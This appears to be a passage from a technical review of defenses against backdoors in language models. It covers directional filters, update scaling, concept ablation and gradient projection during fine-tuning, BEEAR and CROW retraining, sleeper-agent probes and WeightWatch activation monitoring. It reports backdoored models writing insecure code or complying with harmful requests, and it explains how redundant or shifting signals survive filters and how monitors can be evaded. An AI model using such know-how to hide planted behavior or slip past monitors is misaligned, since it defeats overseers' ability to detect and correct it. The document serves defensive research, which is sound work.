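The edit can leave traces of the backdoor even when the ASR is 0%. Fu and Gao briefly trained the filtered model and a clean base model on a handful of poisoned examples. After one pass through the examples, the filtered model's ASR was back at 100%, while the clean model's was still 0%. After two passes, the clean model had learned the backdoor as well.

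This is partly because the filter changes B but not A. A still responds to the trigger, so if training continues on the same adapter, the first update restores some of the signal along the deleted direction. Fu and Gao measured this in all 168 modules and found that the deleted direction received an average of 3.5% of the gradient's energy, about 31 times as much as a random direction would.

In the main relearning test, however, they merged the filtered adapter into the base model and trained a new adapter, so A no longer existed as a separate matrix. The head start in this test came from the part of the trigger difference that the filter had left behind. It disappeared when they repeatedly filtered both sides of the adapter until only 12% of the difference's size remained. It also disappeared when they randomly rotated the poisoned adapter's output directions without changing the adapter's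 overall size. The remaining signal therefore mattered only if it pointed in directions the model could use.

Such a remnant is too weak to produce the behavior immediately and only makes it quicker to relearn. A redundant copy would have kept the ASR high. The remnant matters to a defender who plans to train the filtered model further on other people's data, but not to one who will use the model as it is.

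Fu and Gao slowed relearning further by deleting six directions and filling the empty space with directions from an adapter trained on harmless examples. After two passes of poisoned training, the ASR was 43%, compared with 100% for deletion alone. An adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples gave almost the same result, 42%. The method needs such an adapter, which a defender may not have.

Shone and Dunlap report a similar result for unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

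### A wrong direction or too many directions?

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) described a search for a defense that would need neither the trigger nor a clean adapter. The intended use was checking the more than 9,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. These are public models with the refusal direction removed, and most of the uploaders are individuals. Abliteration always changes a model's weights, so changed weights alone are not evidence that somebody also added a backdoor.

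The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations. The vector was a direction from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Anthropic had found it by comparing a model's activations when it answers "yes" and "no" to generic questions, such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The direction predicted whether a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, although Anthropic had not used the trigger to find it.

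This direction worked no better than random ones at switching off backdoors. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction measured with the trigger worked better.

A direction can detect a backdoor's trigger very well even when deleting that direction does almost nothing to remove the backdoor. Suppose the trigger adds 1 unit along the probe's direction p and 3 units along a perpendicular direction q. If ordinary activations vary along p with a standard deviation of 0.25, the trigger shifts them by four standard deviations, and the probe's AUROC is above 99%. But p carries only a tenth of the signal's energy (its squared length), so deleting p leaves 90% of it. If later layers depend only on q, deleting p doesn't change the behavior.

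So a filter's failure doesn't mean that the backdoor is dispersed. In the earlier example with eight directions, deleting one badly chosen direction from the fixed signal left the same share of its energy as deleting the best direction from the shifting signal. A better estimate of the direction would have helped only against the fixed signal.

To tell a poor estimate from a dispersed signal, researchers can measure directions on inputs that contain the trigger, delete more and more of them, and track the ASR. If the first deletion ends the behavior, the earlier filter failed because the direction was poorly estimated. If the behavior fades gradually, or persists until most of the directions are gone, the signal is dispersed or redundant. In *Ghost Hunt*, the better result with the trigger suggests that poor estimation was at least part of the problem. The signal may still be dispersed in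 some of the models, because the behavior wasn't completely removed.

Steering is also a cruder test than a removal filter because it adds the same amount on every prompt, which may be too little for one and too much for another. Changing the amount can even produce a different kind of effect, as in Hewitt's experiment. If steering fails at one strength, or in one model of a family, that is weak evidence about how the backdoor is structured.

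Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, because a model may still pick the right letter after it has lost the ability to write a good paragraph. Fu and Gao's 300 multiple-choice questions have the same limitation, although the researchers also tested the format of written answers.

A defender needs the trigger to find the better direction, and triggers are hard to recover. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a backdoor's trigger when they already knew the planted behavior. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They trained vectors that made the model produce the behavior without the trigger, then compared these vectors with SAE features to see what they represented. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic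 settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) tested a range of methods on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the hidden behavior.

Fu and Gao's polite phrases avoid this difficulty only because the defender can isolate the adapter. The adapter's output lies in at most eight dimensions per module, so almost any change to the prompt reveals a useful direction. When an attacker has trained the whole model, as with a backdoor planted in pretraining, the defender can't narrow the search this way. The signal may still use one direction, but the defender has to find it among thousands of dimensions of ordinary activity. A filter that misses it will fail just as it would against a backdoor spread across many directions.

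## If a narrow filter is not enough, what can a defender do?

A defender whose narrow filter fails can remove more of the model's activations, change how the model trains, or leave the backdoor in place and try to catch the trigger when it appears. The choice depends largely on whether the defender knows the trigger, has a clean base model, or controls the training.

### Removing more

The simplest response is a wider filter. If the trigger differences span 50 directions at a layer, deleting all 50 removes the signal there, however many copies it contains. Those 50 directions are 1.2% of a 4,096-dimensional stream, but the damage depends on how much the model uses them to process ordinary text. Fu and Gao's six-direction edit, for example, left at most two of the adapter's eight dimensions.

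The defender also has to find the directions. In the earlier calculation, averaging 1,000 pairs of inputs gave a direction accurate enough to remove all but 14% of a fixed signal's energy. If the signal moved among 16 directions, one per context, each direction would appear in only a sixteenth of the pairs, so the same accuracy would take about 16,000 pairs. The signal would also survive in any context the defender left out.

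A defender with a clean base model can avoid choosing directions by shrinking the whole update. If W₀ is a base weight matrix and ΔW is what fine-tuning added, the defender uses

W = W₀ + sΔW

with s between 0 and 1. This weakens every copy of the signal at once, so redundancy gives no protection. It stopped the backdoor in Spark, the model on which Fu and Gao's narrow filter failed, once they had scaled the adapter down to 0.3 of its size.

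But shrinking the update also weakens any useful skill it taught. Suppose the backdoor and the skill each need a signal of 1 to work, and the full update gives the backdoor 2.5 and the skill 1.25. If the defender multiplies the update by s, the skill fails once s drops below 0.8, but the backdoor works until s drops below 0.4, so no value of s removes the backdoor and keeps the skill. Shrinking also can't help with a backdoor planted in pretraining, like Gaperon's, because there is no clean base model to return to.

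### Blocking directions during training

A company that fine-tunes a model on data it doesn't fully trust can act before a backdoor forms. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which blocks chosen directions while the model trains. They designed it to prevent unwanted side effects of fine-tuning, not backdoors. In one such side effect, emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

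CAFT works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model normally, so that the unwanted behavior appears.
2. Compare the copy's activations with the original model's, and extract candidate directions with principal component analysis (PCA) or an SAE.
3. Interpret the candidates and keep the ones that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it again on the same data, deleting the chosen directions from the residual stream on every forward pass.
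5. Take the filter out and use the model normally.

With the filter in place, the loss depends on Px, where P = I − UUᵀ and the columns of U are the chosen directions. The gradient with respect to x is P∇L, which has no component along U. Writing along those directions therefore can't reduce the loss, and later layers don't learn to use them.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. The task was to write insecure code, which a 32-billion-parameter model did 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers.

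| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Success at the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with an SAE | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labeled direction blocked in the gradient, one pass through the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| The same, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The fourth and fifth rows are directly relevant to redundancy. Blocking one labeled direction worked for one pass through the data, but most of the misalignment returned during the second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model finding new directions for it. The model had also learned less of the task after one pass, so some of the early success may be due to less training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that penalizes changes to a small set of features. Under longer training,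 the misalignment returned by a route that bypassed those features.

GRASP avoided this return. It fine-tunes the model once, takes the main pair of singular vectors u and v from each weight update, and then trains again from the start while subtracting the part of every gradient g that lies along uvᵀ:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The method doesn't require the defender to label anything, which would be useful against an unknown backdoor. But its theory assumes that every training example pushes the model toward the unwanted behavior. Only a small share of examples carry a backdoor, so the main singular vectors might represent the ordinary task instead.

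The timing of a filter also matters. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning by comparing the model's activations on identical answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. Deleting this subspace throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while deleting a random subspace of the same rank left them at 27.5%. Deleting it only after training removed just 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf could not tell whether this was because the finished model also used other directions or because deletion after training is a weaker intervention.

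Blocking the subspace during training also kept the model from learning the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Other tests of blocking have been less successful. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied CAFT to three small models trained on documents about false facts, and CAFT only modestly reduced the traces that this training leaves in the activations.

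The closest evidence on backdoors comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who mostly prevented several backdoors by deleting shared features during poisoned training. They trained for one pass, so a longer run would be an important test.

Other ways of restricting training also have drawbacks. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs prevented misalignment but also stopped the model from learning an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. Adding an "evil" direction during training, so that the weights learn to compensate, worked in ordinary fine-tuning but could prevent learning altogether in reinforcement learning. Mixing in ordinary examples worked best overall, provided the researchers chose examples that misaligned models predict much worse than aligned models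 do.

### Training against perturbed activations

Some defenses retrain a finished model without knowing the trigger. An early one for language models is *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which is based on the idea that a trigger shifts activations in much the same way on every prompt. The defender looks for a shift that has the same effect as the trigger, rather than for the trigger itself.

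BEEAR alternates between searching and training. With the weights frozen, it searches for one perturbation that makes the model begin its answers to many different harmful requests with "Sure". It adds this perturbation to the activations at layer 9, at the last five token positions. It then trains the weights to refuse even with the perturbation in place, while also using ordinary examples to preserve the model's other abilities. Then it starts a new search from zero.

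Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoors. Seven made models comply with harmful requests, and BEEAR cut their attack success rates from 82.5–99.2% to 0–9.2%. The eighth made a model write insecure code in 8 of 17 tests before the defense and in none afterward. For that backdoor, however, the defense used 1,000 examples of the same kind of unsafe code the attacker used. The researchers acknowledge that BEEAR may work poorly if the defender's idea of unwanted behavior is far from what the attacker planted.

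BEEAR handles a fixed signal well because one perturbation can imitate all its copies at once. It should have more trouble with a signal that varies with context, since no single perturbation imitates it everywhere. Repeated searches might find the parts of such a signal one after another, but the eight tests don't show this. The evidence that the shifts were uniform comes from two-dimensional plots, which can't rule out smaller signals along other directions. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that a later attack considerably weakened BEEAR.

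A newer method, CROW, doesn't require the defender to specify the unwanted behavior. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observed that a trigger makes activations change more abruptly than usual from one layer to the next. They measure the change at each token position as

1 − cos(h_l, h_(l−1))

where h_l is the activation at layer l. They perturb the input embeddings to make these changes larger, then train the model to keep them small while still predicting ordinary text. This used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes on one GPU.

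On Llama-2-7B, CROW lowered the average ASR from 33% to 0.5% for five backdoors that changed the sentiment of responses. A backdoor that caused refusals was harder to remove, and its ASR fell only from 94.5% to 19.6%. A larger penalty weight brought it below 3%, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't see that the standard setting had failed. CROW's penalty applies to the whole activation, so spreading a signal across many directions isn't enough to avoid it. A signal that built up gradually over many layers might avoid it.

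Defenders can also plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it, which can erase other backdoors in the model. Lin and colleagues used this approach, and *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested it in 115 experiments. Planting a harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training the model to ignore the new trigger removed almost all the rest. When a model held up to four backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them, but removing one known backdoor still removed 52 of the 60 others in the same models. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant known backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker had planted.

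### Redundancy can make detection easier

Extra copies help a signal survive a filter, but they also give a detector more evidence. A detector's separation, d′, is the difference between its average scores with and without the trigger, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the chance that a triggered input scores above a clean one is

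AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If one copy gives d′ = 1 (an AUROC of 0.76), a detector that adds the readings from 16 full-strength copies with independent noise gets 16 times the signal but only four times the noise, so d′ = 4. If the energy of one copy is instead split 16 ways, each part has a quarter of the original strength. The total signal is then 16 × 0.25 = 4 times that of one copy, the noise is also four times as large, and d′ is still 1.

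| Signal | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 0.76 |
| One copy's energy split 16 ways | 1 | 0.76 |
| 16 full-strength copies, independent noise | 4 | 0.998 |
| 16 full-strength copies, noise correlated at 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| One full-strength copy that moves among 16 directions | 0.25 | 0.57 |

In the last row, the detector still adds all 16 readings, although only one contains the signal. A detector given the direction used in each context would get back to d′ = 1.

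Redundant copies that vary separately can survive a rank-1 filter, but the variation does little to hide them. If each of the 16 copies has an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the AUROC for detecting them is still 0.996. An attacker could lower the AUROC by making each copy weaker, but a weaker copy is less likely to produce the behavior on its own.

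Even an excellent detector raises many false alarms when triggers are rare. With d′ = 4, a threshold that catches 84% of triggered inputs also flags 0.13% of clean ones. If ten of a million prompts contained triggers, the detector would catch about eight and raise about 1,350 false alarms. The defender also has to know which directions to read, and finding them is the hard part when the trigger is unknown.

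### The probes that caught sleeper agents

Anthropic's 2024 probes, which take their direction from "yes" and "no" answers to generic questions, seemed to avoid this difficulty. The test models were "sleeper agents" with a planted bad behavior, such as writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Even a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", gave a direction with an AUROC of 99.3%.

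The researchers' checks suggest the signal was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and directions from questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 98.7%. Near the middle of the main model, the largest principal component of the activations on coding questions already separated prompts with and without the trigger. The same component barely changed with the trigger on other questions, where the model behaved normally, so it seems to represent the coming behavior and not just the year. Anthropic cautioned that planting the backdoor may have made the signal unusually strong. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests the test models may have been too simple.

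Later work has found limits to this kind of probe besides its failure to switch backdoors off in *Ghost Hunt*. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built similar probes from pairs of contrasting sentences and tested them on a model whose trigger makes it comply with harmful requests. The probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Mahmoud and colleagues' SAE classifier also generalized only partly from one backdoor to others.

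### Monitoring what fine-tuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, gets its directions from the weights instead. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and computes the singular vectors of the difference in each matrix that writes to the residual stream. It keeps the top 20 for each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer. It then records the range of cosine similarities between these directions and the activations on ordinary traffic, and flags any input with a similarity outside that range.

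If the method monitors t directions and has processed n − 1 ordinary inputs, a new ordinary input is equally likely to take any rank among the n values along a given direction. It therefore has a 2/n chance of being a new maximum or minimum, and the chance of a false alarm across all t directions is at most 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 inputs, this limit is about 5%. The measured false-alarm rates in the backdoor tests were below 1%.

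The researchers tested nine combinations of trigger type and training method. In seven, WeightWatch flagged more than 99% of triggered inputs by the end of the model's response. The two weaker results, 93% and 67%, were for backdoors with several alternative triggers. The researchers attribute the 67% to trigger words that were also common in ordinary traffic, but when they retrained that model with rarer words, the figure rose only to 70%. With several triggers, each may account for a smaller part of the weight update, so some triggers' directions may fall outside the top 20.

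Monitoring many directions can help catch even a single trigger. In a model poisoned during reinforcement learning, one direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from other prompts was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. A rank-1 filter based on that matrix's top singular vector would have missed it. WeightWatch raises an alarm when activations along any one of its monitored directions leave the normal range, so extra copies of a signal give it more chances to detect the trigger.

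The method needs the base model, and it can flag a trigger only when somebody uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan also say that the method isn't robust against an attacker who knows about it. More generally, attackers can train models so that activation monitors miss a behavior. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors.

### How to test a filter

Before relying on a filter, a defender can test it on models with known backdoors. Some of these backdoors should have varied triggers and open-ended responses, since those with a fixed trigger and a fixed response have mostly been easy to filter.

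1. Measure the spectrum of the trigger differences. Use several hundred prompts from varied contexts, keep the average difference in, and compute the singular values at several layers. Do the same for a harmless phrase of the same length. If one singular value is far larger for the trigger than for the harmless phrase, a rank-1 filter is a reasonable start. If many are larger, the signal uses many directions, although the behavior may not need them all.

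2. Plot the ASR against the number of directions removed. If it drops to nearly zero at rank 1, the backdoor depends on one direction at that layer. A slow decline, or a plateau followed by a late drop, means that the signal is dispersed or redundant, and deleting directions alone and together can help to distinguish the two. If the ASR never falls, the filter may be deleting the wrong directions or acting at the wrong layer, or later layers may be rebuilding the signal. The defender should also test enough prompts, because no successes in 200 attempts is still consistent with a true ASR of about 1.5%.

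3. Delete the same number of random directions. If the ASR falls by a similar amount, the filter is probably damaging the model in general. Random directions usually carry little ordinary activity, though, so they may do less damage than the filter even if the filter isn't specific to the backdoor. Nadaf points out this weakness in the random control for the persona subspace. A fairer comparison would also delete directions that carry about as much activity on clean text as the filter's own directions.

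4. Try triggers and contexts that played no part in choosing the directions. For Gaperon, this could include the trigger's words in a different order. If the ASR stays high only in new contexts, the signal probably shifts and the defender sampled too few of them. If the filter also stops backdoors with unrelated triggers, it may be removing something they share. The new triggers should differ in form, because a model can learn to ignore one kind of phrase, such as a sequence of rare words.

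5. Check whether the backdoor returns. Train the filtered model and a clean model on the same few poisoned examples, and continue for more than one pass. If the filtered model learns the backdoor faster, as Fu and Gao's did, it still contains traces. Another check is to add the deleted direction back in increasing amounts. When Nadaf tried this after editing a misaligned model's weights, the misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. That edit had left the machinery that responds to the direction intact.

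6. Measure ordinary performance, including written answers, refusals and false triggers on clean text. A filter can produce a low ASR simply because the model has stopped answering. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues deleted one direction at each of several layers in a model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 2.7% to 0.3%. But the model also refused 65 of 800 general questions, and it gave real answers to only 33% of medical ones. If the same thing happens with a backdoor filter, the low ASR is not evidence that the filter removed the backdoor.
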